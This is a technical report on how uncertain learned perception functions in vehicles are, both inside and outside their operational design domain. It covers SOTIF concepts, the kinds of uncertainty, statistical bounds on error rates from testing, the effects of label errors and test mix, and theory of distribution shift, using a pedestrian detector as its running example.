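# How uncertain learned driving functions are in predicted and unpredicted operating conditions

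## Which operating conditions count as predicted?

A learned driving function is a perception or control component of a vehicle whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it as rules. A typical example is a pedestrian detector, which takes a camera image and outputs a box around each person in it, with a confidence score for each box. Engineers collect images, mark the people in them, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the detector's parameters until its boxes match the marks as closely as the procedure can manage. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car making, lists this reliance on data as one of two main differences from classical software, whose behaviour is determined by written instructions.

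The difference affects safety. An engineer can read a braking rule to find out what it does on a wet road, but nobody can read a detector's parameters that way, so most knowledge of its behaviour in rain comes from testing it on images of rain. Delseny and colleagues split the error of a learned component into three parts. Approximation error is the distance between the true relation and the best function that the chosen type of model can express. Optimisation error arises when training ends at a function worse than the best one the data would allow. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and any sample comes from particular streets, months and weather.

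Suppose an automatic emergency braking system uses such a detector to stop the car when a collision with a person looks imminent. Its designers intend it for urban roads in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 60 km/h. They considered heavy snow and excluded it from the intended conditions. None of them thought of a person carrying a large mirror across the road, which would make the camera record reflected sky and parked cars in place of the person's torso.

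The operational design domain (ODD) is the designers' written statement of the conditions in which a driving function is intended to operate. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. An ODD can restrict place, time of day, weather, traffic and the vehicle's own state, including its speed. In its definition of the ODD, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) notes that "designed" means "specified". A condition therefore belongs to the ODD if the designers specified it, whether or not the detector works in that condition.

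### Harm without a fault

Car safety standards long concentrated on malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug, which the ISO 26262 series covers. But a pedestrian detector can also contribute to harm by failing to detect a person in the road when the camera works and the code runs as built. ISO covers this kind of harm in a separate standard, ISO 21448, which defines "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. Its scope includes emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1 (assistance) to level 5 (full automation). A second edition was in working draft in July 2026 and had the same definition.

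A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit of performance, such as a sensor range that is too short. It can lead to harm only when a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the driving scenario, activates it. The component then produces a deficient output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the confusion, and the insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception software.

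*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives another worked case, in which an automated car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can only partly observe the load of a vehicle ahead. The ice triggers this performance limit, and the car does not increase its distance. The car's designers also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for falling loads, and a plate sliding off the roof triggers this flaw in the specification. The first hazardous behaviour in this case is an omission, as it is when a pedestrian detector outputs nothing and the car carries on.

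Putze and colleagues also found that the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. Hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency are all defined using "hazardous behaviour", a term that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines, and the obvious way to define it would use the terms that already depend on it. Putze and colleagues fix this by starting from harm, meaning injury to people. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The rest of this report uses these definitions, which seem to match what practitioners already mean.

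Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Designers set an acceptance criterion for it, for example a maximum number of accidents per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. They then choose a validation target, such as an endurance run of fixed length without hazardous behaviour, and use the result to argue that the criterion is met. A vehicle that drives itself also needs a minimal risk condition, usually a stable stop, that it can enter when it cannot complete a trip. A vehicle that automates only emergency braking still has a driver who can stop it.

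### Four areas, and what their size means

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the usual numbering, to which the pedestrian detector supplies examples:

- Area 1, known and not hazardous: an adult crosses a dry street at noon.
- Area 2, known and hazardous: a child steps out between parked vans and is in view for a fraction of a second.
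- Area 3, unknown and hazardous: the person with the mirror.
- Area 4, unknown and not hazardous: a person in a full-body mascot costume, whom nobody thought of and whom the detector happens to box correctly.

Designers deal with area 2 mainly by changing the function and with area 3 mainly by testing.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) repeats a caution from the standard that, in diagrams of the four areas, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. In an invented example, one known scenario leads to a collision once in a million kilometres, and each of a thousand unknown scenarios does so once in ten billion. If the collisions are equally severe, the unknown scenarios together add a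 tenth as much risk as the known one. If each unknown scenario occurred a hundred times as often, together they would add ten times as much risk as the known one, although the number of scenarios would be the same.

The four areas do not fully settle which conditions count as predicted. Patel and colleagues describe them as sorting scenarios within the ODD, so heavy snow belongs to none of them when the ODD excludes it. Under the ISO standard, however, a driver who activates an automated system outside its ODD commits "direct misuse", and foreseeable direct misuse is a potential triggering condition, whether or not the vehicle can prevent the activation. A condition the designers excluded can therefore still contribute to the system's risk. Classifying such a condition requires looking at where the design's boundaries lie.

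### Three boundaries that do not coincide

A development team defines the conditions it has dealt with in at least three ways. The first is the written ODD, which lists a few parameters and their permitted ranges. The second is the list of specific conditions that designers compile during hazard analysis, deciding for each one whether the function must handle it or must not drive in it. The third is the range of conditions covered by the training and test data. These three sets of conditions do not fully match.

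Training data can fall partly outside the operational design domain (ODD), even in a dataset made for a narrow purpose. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers wrote down the ODD, checked an existing set of 12,212 synthetic training images against it, and found that only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside. They removed the rest before training. The check covered only the aircraft's position and attitude because the images carried no record of weather, so it could not have found mismatches on other parameters. The 64% figure comes from a single aviation dataset and is of little use for estimating the share in driving datasets, but those too may fall partly outside their ODD without anyone having intended it.

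Dario and colleagues nonetheless draw the data as a region inside the ODD in their general scheme, because certification authorities recommend collecting data to match an ODD specified beforehand. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that in principle neither region need contain the other. They also add the model scope, the set of all inputs on which a given model is correct. It can exclude inputs that resemble the training data and include unfamiliar ones, so a model can still be wrong in a predicted condition. Nobody can draw the model scope in advance, because that would require the right answer for every possible input, so it doesn't help decide which conditions count as predicted.

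Authors use "in-distribution" in different senses. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), an "in-ODD" input is one that fits the component's defined input space, while an "in-distribution" input is one that fits the function's intent. Elsewhere, "in-distribution" generally means similar to the training data, as it does in the table below.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how the written ODD can differ from the designers' knowledge. It specifies the ODD of a learned take-off function by two parameters, altitude and airspeed, with an upper airspeed limit of Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that limit during take-off. If the function was also meant for them, the ODD as operated is wider than the ODD as specified,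 and data that look like outliers should have been within the specified ODD.

The opposite mistake, admitting data that the ODD should exclude, is more awkward. The two parameters do not include air temperature, so in warmer air than the training data came from, the model can receive a reading that is well within the permitted ranges and looks ordinary but is wrong for the aircraft's state. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall within an ODD only because it lacks a parameter that would have excluded them. The mirror is an example, because the scene meets the ODD's conditions (an urban street, daylight, a dry road and a speed of 40 km/h) and the ODD has no parameter for reflective objects.

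Answering yes or no for each of the three boundaries gives eight combinations. All the examples are for the pedestrian detector. "Listed" means that the designers foresaw the condition and made a decision about it, whatever that decision was.

| Written ODD admits it | Listed | In the data | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Adult crossing in light rain at noon | Covered |
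| Yes | Yes | No | Wheelchair user in light rain: designers require detection, but have no such images | Predicted, evidence missing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Mascot costume, in a few hundred frames from a carnival day | Unpredicted |
| Yes | No | No | Person carrying a large mirror | Unpredicted |
| No | Yes | Yes | Night, in a purchased image set that mixes day and night | Excluded |
| No | Yes | No | Heavy snow | Excluded |
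| No | No | Yes | Deck of a car ferry, filmed because the recording crew left the camera on | Unpredicted |
| No | No | No | A beach that drivers use as a short cut at low tide | Unpredicted |

The three yes-or-no columns together determine the groups. A condition is covered if the designers listed it as part of the function's job and gathered evidence for it. The covered conditions make up the design envelope. A condition is excluded if the designers foresaw it and listed it as off limits, whether or not the data include it. Any condition that nobody listed is unpredicted, even if the wording of the ODD allows it.

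The wheelchair user fits none of the three groups. The designers predicted this condition but have no images of it, so it is neither unpredicted nor part of the design envelope. They still have to gather the evidence or move the condition to the excluded list. Conditions like this are probably common, since listing a condition takes far less work than collecting data for it.

The table classes the beach as unpredicted even though the ODD rules it out by admitting only urban roads. An ODD that lists what is permitted forbids everything else, so a simple check of the car's position on a map could switch the function off on a beach that no designer ever thought about. The car may therefore be protected in an unpredicted condition, but nobody has evidence about the detector's error rate there, or has asked for any. The mascot costume is also unpredicted, although the detector may handle it well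 after a few hundred frames, because a designer who does not know that the frames exist has never measured the result and cannot count on it.

### How finely must a list describe things?

A weakness of this scheme is that whether a condition counts as predicted depends on how specific the list must be. If broad entries are enough, a designer could claim to have predicted a person carrying a mirror, since "pedestrians" is surely on the list, and by the same argument to have predicted nearly everything. But if the list must mention every detail, an adult in a red coat who crosses from the left in light rain is unpredicted unless somebody wrote down red coats.

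Requiring evidence helps somewhat. A condition counts as covered only if the data contain it in the respects that make a difference to the detector. Presumably a red coat makes little difference and a mirror in place of a torso makes a lot, but these are guesses, and Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people are poor judges of what matters to a learned component. People write the ODD from their own understanding of what varies and what is difficult, whereas a neural network operates on arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid give the example of a painted wall that a widely used object detector labels as a bus. Fog and rain are hard for human drivers but may not be hard for the network, and something no driver would notice might be.

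They propose probing the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, and basing the safety analysis on that domain. Their short position paper contains no experiments, and they say they do not know how feasible the idea is. Their diagnosis does not depend on whether the remedy works, though. If designers cannot tell by inspection which differences matter, they also cannot tell by inspection where a covered condition ends, so the line between covered and unpredicted conditions stays somewhat blurred however many conditions they list.

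The set of predicted conditions also changes over time. ISO describes an insufficiency as known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. When an engineer reads a report about a mirror, the mirror becomes a predicted condition for that team, even though the detector hasn't changed, and the team has to decide which list it belongs on.

### Three kinds of not knowing

Uncertainty about how a detector will perform in light rain, in heavy snow and in front of a mirror differs in kind as well as in amount. Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate the kinds with a universe that contains only two planets. An engineer can model it with Newton's laws, which give every later position from the starting positions and velocities. The engineer can also repeatedly record where the planets are and estimate the probability of finding each one in each region of space.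 Both models are sound, so whether a planet's position is "random" depends partly on which model the engineer chose.

Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness inside a chosen probabilistic model. Even an engineer who knows the exact probabilities of a planet's positions cannot tell from them where the planet is. Epistemic uncertainty is imprecise knowledge of the model itself. Probabilities estimated from a finite number of observations differ from the actual ones, though the gap tends to narrow with more observations. The Newtonian model can also have epistemic uncertainty. If the planets are lumpy bodies instead of ideal points, its simple formula is slightly off, and the engineer may not have the details needed to correct it. Ontological uncertainty is ignorance of something the model leaves out altogether, such as a third planet that makes the others move in a way neither the probabilistic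 nor the Newtonian model allows.

Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they link epistemic uncertainty to a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty to its correctness, and suggest surprise as a subjective sign of ontological uncertainty. In their example, an engineer who knows that planets are lumpy, but not how lumpy, has epistemic uncertainty. If the engineer had never imagined that a planet could be anything but a point, the uncertainty due to the same lumps would be ontological. They keep the distinction because the remedies differ. More measurement reduces epistemic uncertainty, but for ontological uncertainty they put more hope in observing systems in service than in anything a designer can build in beforehand.

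For the pedestrian detector, the kinds of uncertainty roughly match the groups of conditions. The designers have test results for light rain, so the remaining uncertainty comes from chance and some imprecision. They know they lack results for heavy snow, so the uncertainty there is epistemic and large. The mirror, like the third planet, is something nobody thought of. The match is only rough because a covered condition can also include something nobody thought of, such as a type of windscreen that no test car had.

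The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also separates how likely the detector is to fail on the next image from how well anyone knows that likelihood. An error rate is the share of cases in given conditions in which the component's output breaks its safety requirement, here the share of images with a pedestrian for whom the detector outputs no box. Suppose one team tests the detector on 100 such images and counts 2 misses, and another tests it on 10,000 and counts 200. Both teams estimate an error rate of 2%, and so a 2% chance of a miss on the next image. The performance uncertainty is the range of true error rates compatible with the evidence. If the images are independent draws from the same conditions, that range, at the usual 95% level, is about 0.2% to 7% for the small test and about 1.7% to 2.3% for the large one.

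The two parts add up exactly. Write *X* for the outcome on the next image, 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and *p* for the unknown error rate. Then

Var(*X*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*).

The first term on the right is the aleatory part, the average variance of outcomes when the rate is known. It is close to 0.02 for both teams, and only a better detector would lower it, not more testing. Var(*p*) is the epistemic part, which is about 0.0002 after 100 images and about 0.000002 after 10,000. It hardly matters for a single image, so a prediction about the next frame can look equally good after 100 images or 10,000. It matters a great deal when deciding whether a million cars may use the detector, because they all share the same unknown *p*, and an error in estimating it does not average out across the fleet.

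The formula has no term for the mirror. It applies only if the next image comes from the same conditions as the tested images, so the interval from 1.7% to 2.3% holds only for pedestrians like those in the 10,000 images. Another million images of ordinary pedestrians would narrow the interval further but would not reduce the uncertainty about the error rate for people behind mirrors.

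## How uncertain is performance in the conditions a function was designed for?

After 10,000 test images, the range for the pedestrian detector's error rate is 1.7% to 2.3%. Even for ordinary pedestrians in daylight, this range depends on three assumptions: the images are independent of one another, their labels are correct, and they show the same mix of conditions as the road. Driving datasets often violate all three. Some images also don't contain enough information for any detector to get them right.

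### The safety contract and the assurance gap

An error rate means little until designers have decided what counts as an error. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use a safety contract for this. For every input *i*, the learned model *M* must satisfy

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)).

Whenever an input meets the assumptions *A* about the ODD and the rest of the vehicle, the model's output must meet the guarantee *G*. For the pedestrian detector, *A* might be that the car is within its ODD and the lens is clean, and *G* might be that the model draws a box around every person within braking distance.

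A good guarantee is hard to write. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that a requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road doesn't specify how far away or how hidden the person may be, or how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Suppose the car brakes in time unless the detector misses the same person in five consecutive frames. If it misses 10% of frames at random, the chance of missing any given five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If the misses come in blocks, say because the person's coat matches the wall behind, that chance can approach 1 in 10, even though a test that counts frames separately would still give a miss rate of 10%.

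No detector for real streets will meet the contract for every input, so Burton and Herd require it to hold with a high enough probability:

[sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs that meet *A* and *G*] / [sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs that meet *A*] ≥ *AC*.

Here *P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* within the ODD, and *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability of success, for example 99.9%. (The acceptance criterion for a whole vehicle limits residual risk instead.) The actual failure rate is one minus the left-hand side.

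Nobody can compute the actual failure rate, because nobody knows *P* for real traffic. A test team instead estimates it by dividing the number of tested inputs that break the guarantee by the total number tested. This counts every tested input equally, although some inputs occur far more often on the road than others. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap. The gap can also arise because teams often test a stand-in for the guarantee, such as how well the box overlaps the person, instead of whether the car could have stopped.

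### Images that do not contain the answer

At dusk, which the designers count as daylight until the street lamps come on, a distant person and a bollard can both appear as the same faint smudge a few pixels wide. Suppose 30% of such smudges are people. A detector that works from a single image has to treat them all alike, so it either misses all of those people or outputs boxes that are wrong 70% of the time. More training images cannot reduce this uncertainty, because the people and the bollards look the same in them. The uncertainty is therefore aleatory, but only relative to the sensor, since a sharper camera or the next second of video might show the difference.

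Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has similar limits. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that distant objects return fewer points and that rain disturbs the returns. They trained groups of four networks to draw boxes around cars in KITTI and nuScenes, two public sets of driving recordings, and counted a box as wrong if it overlapped too little with an annotated car. On KITTI, 34% of boxes within about 35 m were wrong, compared with 76% of those farther away. On nuScenes, 33% were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. The networks kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.1, which probably explains part of the high figures. The rain recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not account for the whole difference.

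Some errors look like noise but come from the network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors that find an object in one video frame and lose it in the next, although the image has barely changed. Both frames presumably contain the information needed, so a better network could detect the object in both. A team looking at a single missed person often cannot tell whether noise or the network caused the error.

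### What an error-free test shows

Suppose the detector makes no error on *n* independent images. If its true error rate is *p*, it passes each image with probability 1 − *p* and the whole test with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works for large *n*, and the 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. The true error rate could still be above the limit, but a test without errors would then occur less than one time in twenty. After 3,000 images without an error, the limit is 0.1%, and a single error would raise it to about 0.16%. The same calculation, with kilometres in place of images, gives the distance a test fleet has to drive.

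Suppose 60 of the 3,000 images show pedestrians at dusk. The detector made no errors on these either, but with *n* = 60, the limit for dusk is about 5%, some fifty times higher than for the full set. To claim 0.1% at dusk, a team needs to test the detector on 3,000 dusk images without an error.

These limits assume independent images, but frames from one video are not independent. Consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same place, and its 6,019 validation frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Patel and Jung tested whether the share of wrong boxes stayed within set limits in various conditions. When they counted each frame as one sample, 168 of 240 results were conclusive, but only 5 were when they counted each recorded sequence as one sample. To show that the share is at most 1%, they would have needed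 at least 299 independent sequences without an accepted wrong box to choose a cut-off for uncertain boxes, and another 368 to test that cut-off. Only 24 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes are in daytime rain.

Even whole sequences can be related, since several nuScenes scenes may come from one longer drive and share its car, day and weather. If the 60 dusk images came from two evening drives, counting each drive as one sample would give an upper limit of 78% for dusk, which is too pessimistic because one drive passes many different people. A fair limit lies somewhere between 5% and 78%, but the test can't be used to narrow that range because it produced no errors from which to measure how strongly errors cluster.

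Near-duplicate frames also make the estimated error rate too low when one ends up in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, because the detector has practically seen the test image already. As an example of a remedy, Abrecht and colleagues cite the Cityscapes dataset, whose makers assigned each city to only one of the sets. They also warn that developers leak information about a test set into their designs by evaluating successive models on it.

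### Wrong labels

A test counts disagreements between the detector and the labels, but labels contain mistakes. If annotators overlook a person and the detector does too, the test cannot count it as a miss. The people annotators overlook are probably among the hardest to see, so the estimated miss rate is too low.

Missing labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. In one of their KITTI evaluations, Patel and Jung found 1,536 accepted boxes that counted as wrong, overlapped marked cars barely or not at all, and touched no other kind of marked object. Some of these boxes may surround real but unmarked cars, though Patel and Jung did not measure how many.

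*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) added random errors to the validation labels of Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, at the size it had found in a limited number of recordings. It then scored an existing detection network against the altered labels. The network's scores worsened by more than the margin by which it had led that benchmark. Label errors matter more as the target error rate gets stricter. If one label in 200 is wrong, a test against those labels cannot confirm an error rate of 0.1%, however many images it contains.

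The condition labels on images can also be wrong or crude. Patel and Jung treated a nuScenes scene as rainy if its text description contained the word "rain", which does not distinguish a downpour from a wet road. An error rate "in rain" based on such labels averages over quite different weather.

### How a good average hides a poor subgroup

The effect of a mismatched test mix can be written out. (Noon and dusk will do as the conditions.) For each condition *c*, let *v*(*c*) be its share of the test images and *w*(*c*) its share on the road, *p*(*c*) the detector's actual error rate there and *m*(*c*) the measured one. Then

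actual rate − estimated rate = Σ [*w*(*c*) − *v*(*c*)] *p*(*c*) + Σ *v*(*c*) [*p*(*c*) − *m*(*c*)].

The first sum comes from the difference in mix, and the second from imperfect measurement within each condition. Adding images in the same proportions tends to shrink the second sum but doesn't change the first.

In the example, dusk makes up 2% of the test. Suppose a fifth of the pedestrians whom cars meet in winter appear at dusk, and the error rate there is at its upper limit of about 5%. Dusk alone then adds about 1 percentage point to the actual error rate, ten times the 0.1% limit from the pooled test. A test mix can also overstate the error rate. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) selected high-risk frames, and the detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in them. That figure helps to find weaknesses, but it does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary driving.

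Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a varied set of 100,000 driving images. They sorted the people in the validation images by weather and time of day, and measured a gap between these subgroups.

| Condition | People labelled | People missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 8,549 | 34.7% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35.0% |
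| Rain, night | 375 | 157 | 41.9% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 77.3% |

These figures count every labelled person, however small in the image, so they do not give the miss rate for people directly in front of the car. The comparison between rows is more informative. The 22 people in fog are less than 0.1% of the total, and missing all of them would have raised the overall miss rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

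The detector seems to have a real weakness in fog at dawn or dusk, which Herd and colleagues treat mainly as a gap in the data that calls for more testing or for restricting use. It missed 17 of 22 people in these conditions, so the 95% range for its miss rate is about 55% to 92%, and even the lower end is far above 35%. This assumes that the 22 people are independent cases. If they all stood in two or three images, the evidence for a weakness is much thinner.

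A team finds performance gaps only between the subgroups it compares. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, differences that sorting results by weather would not have shown.

### Modelling rain and distance together

Dividing data into ever finer subgroups soon leaves too little in each. Ten factors with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and 3,000 clean images for every combination would total about 177 million. Designers who want to know how a function performs with a distant, half-hidden person in the rain therefore need a way to share evidence between combinations.

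Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, use Bayesian networks for this. In a Bayesian network each factor is a node, with arrows to the factors it influences, and each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes pointing to it (its parents). The product of the tables gives the probability of any combination:

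*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ).

The lidar network has seven nodes. Weather influences the road surface and the illumination, which both influence reflections. Reflections, occlusion (another object blocks the view) and truncation (part of the object lies outside the view) influence whether the lidar system misses an object. Six factors with three values each have 729 combinations, but if only three of the factors affect misses directly, the table for misses needs just 27 rows.

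To account for distance, Adee and colleagues divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and gave each cell its own copy of the network. They based the network's arrows on the knowledge of two lidar experts and filled in its probability tables using counts from about 20,000 instances, recorded mostly on highways near Stuttgart. For instance, the probability of missing a largely occluded object in a given cell is the number of such objects missed there divided by the number present. This gives a map of miss probabilities around the car, which an engineer can redraw for any listed condition. Misses were rarer close to the car and more common for largely occluded objects.

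The area they considered, 280 by 100 metres, contains 140 such cells, so each cell has an average of about 140 instances to fill all its tables. In some cells the estimated miss probability for fully visible objects was zero while neighbouring cells had clearly higher values, and Adee and colleagues marked these cells for further analysis and more data. Plain counting gives a miss rate of zero after ten detections without a miss, although under the zero-failure bound the rate could be as high as 26%. Herd and colleagues treat sparse data more cautiously, starting from a neutral estimate and updating it with observations. Their test set had one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. Counting gives a miss rate of 100%, while their method gives 67% with a high stated uncertainty.

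It is hard to tell how well the lidar networks predict. Given a factor such as weather or occlusion, they correctly predicted whether the lidar system would miss an object roughly 72% to 76% of the time, but if the system missed a quarter of all objects, always predicting "detected" would be right 75% of the time. Adee and colleagues also say in one place that the score comes from test data and in another that it comes from training data. They acknowledge that rare states such as tunnel lighting have too few examples for reliable tables, and that the experts may have left out important factors. A missing factor does not show up as a wide range in the map, because the network has no node for it.

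### What more data removes

More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from small samples if it comes from the right conditions. Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. Their estimates converged on the true rates, but the ranges for rare situations stayed wider. Routine driving is therefore a slow way to collect data on rare conditions such as dusk. If dusk makes up 2% of recordings, a team has to collect 150,000 images to get 3,000 taken at dusk. Sending cars out at dusk is much faster, though the images still have to come from many separate drives.

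Deliberate recording changes the mix of conditions in the test data, so the team can no longer calculate the overall error rate directly from the pooled results. It has to weight each condition's error rate by that condition's share on the road. Estimating those shares requires separate records, such as how often cars meet pedestrians at dusk, but nobody has to judge whether the detector was right. Patel and Jung add that if a detector meets its limit in every weather condition separately, it meets the limit under any mix of them, as long as each condition on the road resembles its recordings. The team then needs enough independent recordings of each condition instead of the shares.

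Larger datasets do little to correct systematic label errors. If the instructions lead annotators to skip people behind glass doors, another million labels made under the same instructions will omit them too, and will only narrow the range around the wrong error rate. Checking a sample of labels against a second sensor or a second team of annotators would help more. More images would show more precisely how often the smudges at dusk occur, but resolving them would require a different sensor or a longer look.

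Training on the data can also lower the error rate itself. A detector retrained on thousands of dusk images may well miss fewer people at dusk. But it is now a different detector, so the tests the old detector passed are no longer direct evidence about it, and the team can no longer test it on the images used for training.

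## How does performance change outside those conditions?

A team that has measured its pedestrian detector's error rate at noon and at dusk can estimate the rate for a winter with more dusk by reweighting the two measurements. It cannot do this for heavy snow, because it has not measured an error rate in snow. Using the detector in snow introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the data the team used to train and test the detector and the data the detector receives in use. How much the error rate rises depends largely on what has changed.

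### What can change

In the simplest case, familiar objects look different. A detector learns any visual feature that helps it find people in the training images, whether or not that feature works elsewhere. If most people there are dark shapes against pale asphalt, the detector may depend on that contrast and miss people at night, when headlamps make them brighter than the road. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF Entropy*, mention a fatal collision in 2016 in which a car's perception system failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky on a sunny day. Abrecht and colleagues add that a different camera, or a change in how software processes its images, can also produce a shift, so a manufacturer can cause one without any change on the road.

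A detector can also encounter an object that none of its labels fit. Designers fix the labels before training, so the detector outputs either nothing or a wrong label for any other kind of object. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack and which a detector would generally label as pedestrians. The box would be in the right place, but software that assumes walking speed would predict the rider's path badly. Some wrong labels are harmless, as when a detector labels an unfamiliar stop sign as another sign that requires stopping. Ropes and fallen loads, which Peng and colleagues list among the unexpected things on roads, are probably more dangerous, because a detector that has labels only for road users may output nothing. New combinations of familiar things can cause errors too. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network labelled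 a monkey as a person after a guitar was pasted onto the picture.

What an image most likely shows can change even if the image looks the same. At dusk in the streets where the team tested, 30% of the faint smudges were people and the rest were bollards. In a town with few bollards, 90% might be people, so "person" would be the better answer for the same smudge. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) separates the two kinds of change using *P*(*X*), how often each input occurs, and *P*(*Y* | *X*), how likely each answer is given the input. Snow mainly changes *P*(*X*), and the town with few bollards changes *P*(*Y* | *X*).

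Fog, rain and snow degrade lidar data before it reaches the network. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes how they weaken the pulses, scatter some of them back as false points, and leave fewer points on each object. Retraining can help the network handle an unfamiliar pattern of points, but it cannot restore the missing ones.

Heavy snow combines several of these changes, since people wear hoods, snowploughs appear and flakes block the lidar. Abrecht and colleagues also distinguish mismatches that exist at release, such as a region missing from the data, from shifts that develop later as sensors age and fashions change. A team can find a missing region by comparing its recordings with the ODD, but it cannot record vehicles that have not been built yet.

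### An upper limit on the new error rate

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error rate in new conditions. Their proof covers yes-or-no decisions, so consider a simplified detector that only decides whether a patch of an image shows a person. Write *E*(old, *h*) and *E*(new, *h*) for the error rates of a model *h* in the old and new conditions. For every model *h* that the chosen type of network can express,

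*E*(new, *h*) ≤ *E*(old, *h*) + ½*d* + λ.

Any two models' answers differ on some share of the old images and some share of the new images. Half of the distance *d* is the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, *E*(old, *g*) + *E*(new, *g*), that any single model *g* can achieve.

To prove the bound, let *g* be the model with that lowest total. On a new image, *h* can be wrong only if *g* is wrong or if *h* and *g* disagree, so *E*(new, *h*) is at most *E*(new, *g*) plus their rate of disagreement on new images. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than their rate of disagreement on old images. They can disagree on an old image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on old images is at most *E*(old, *h*) + *E*(old, *g*). The two errors of *g* sum to λ, so combining these inequalities gives the bound.

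A team can estimate *d* without labels, since checking whether two models disagree on an image doesn't require the right answer. For large shifts, though, *d* is often too large to be useful. A network large enough to detect pedestrians can almost certainly tell night from day. If so, the same type of network can express one model that answers "yes" to every night image and "no" to every day image, and another that always answers "no". These two models disagree on every night image and no day image, so ½*d* is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

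Estimating *d* from samples also requires an allowance for chance, which Ben-David and colleagues give as

4 √[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*].

Here *m* is the number of unlabelled images from each set of conditions and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension *v* is a measure of the models' flexibility, defined as the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. If *v* is 1,000, *m* is one million and δ is 5%, the allowance alone is about 0.68, and a modern network would have a far larger *v*. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what the new error rate depends on than for calculating it.

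### Why λ needs labels

Nobody can find λ without labels from the new conditions. Suppose the images contain only the smudges seen at dusk, and a detector never boxes them. In the old town, 30% of the smudges are people, so the detector's error rate is 30%. The team then films a new town where the smudges look exactly the same, so *d* is zero. If 30% of these are people too, the detector's error rate is still 30% and λ is 0.6. If 90% are people, its error rate is 90% and λ is 0.8, because the model with the lowest combined error is now one that boxes every smudge. The unlabelled recordings are identical in both cases, so the team cannot use them to work out which case it is in.

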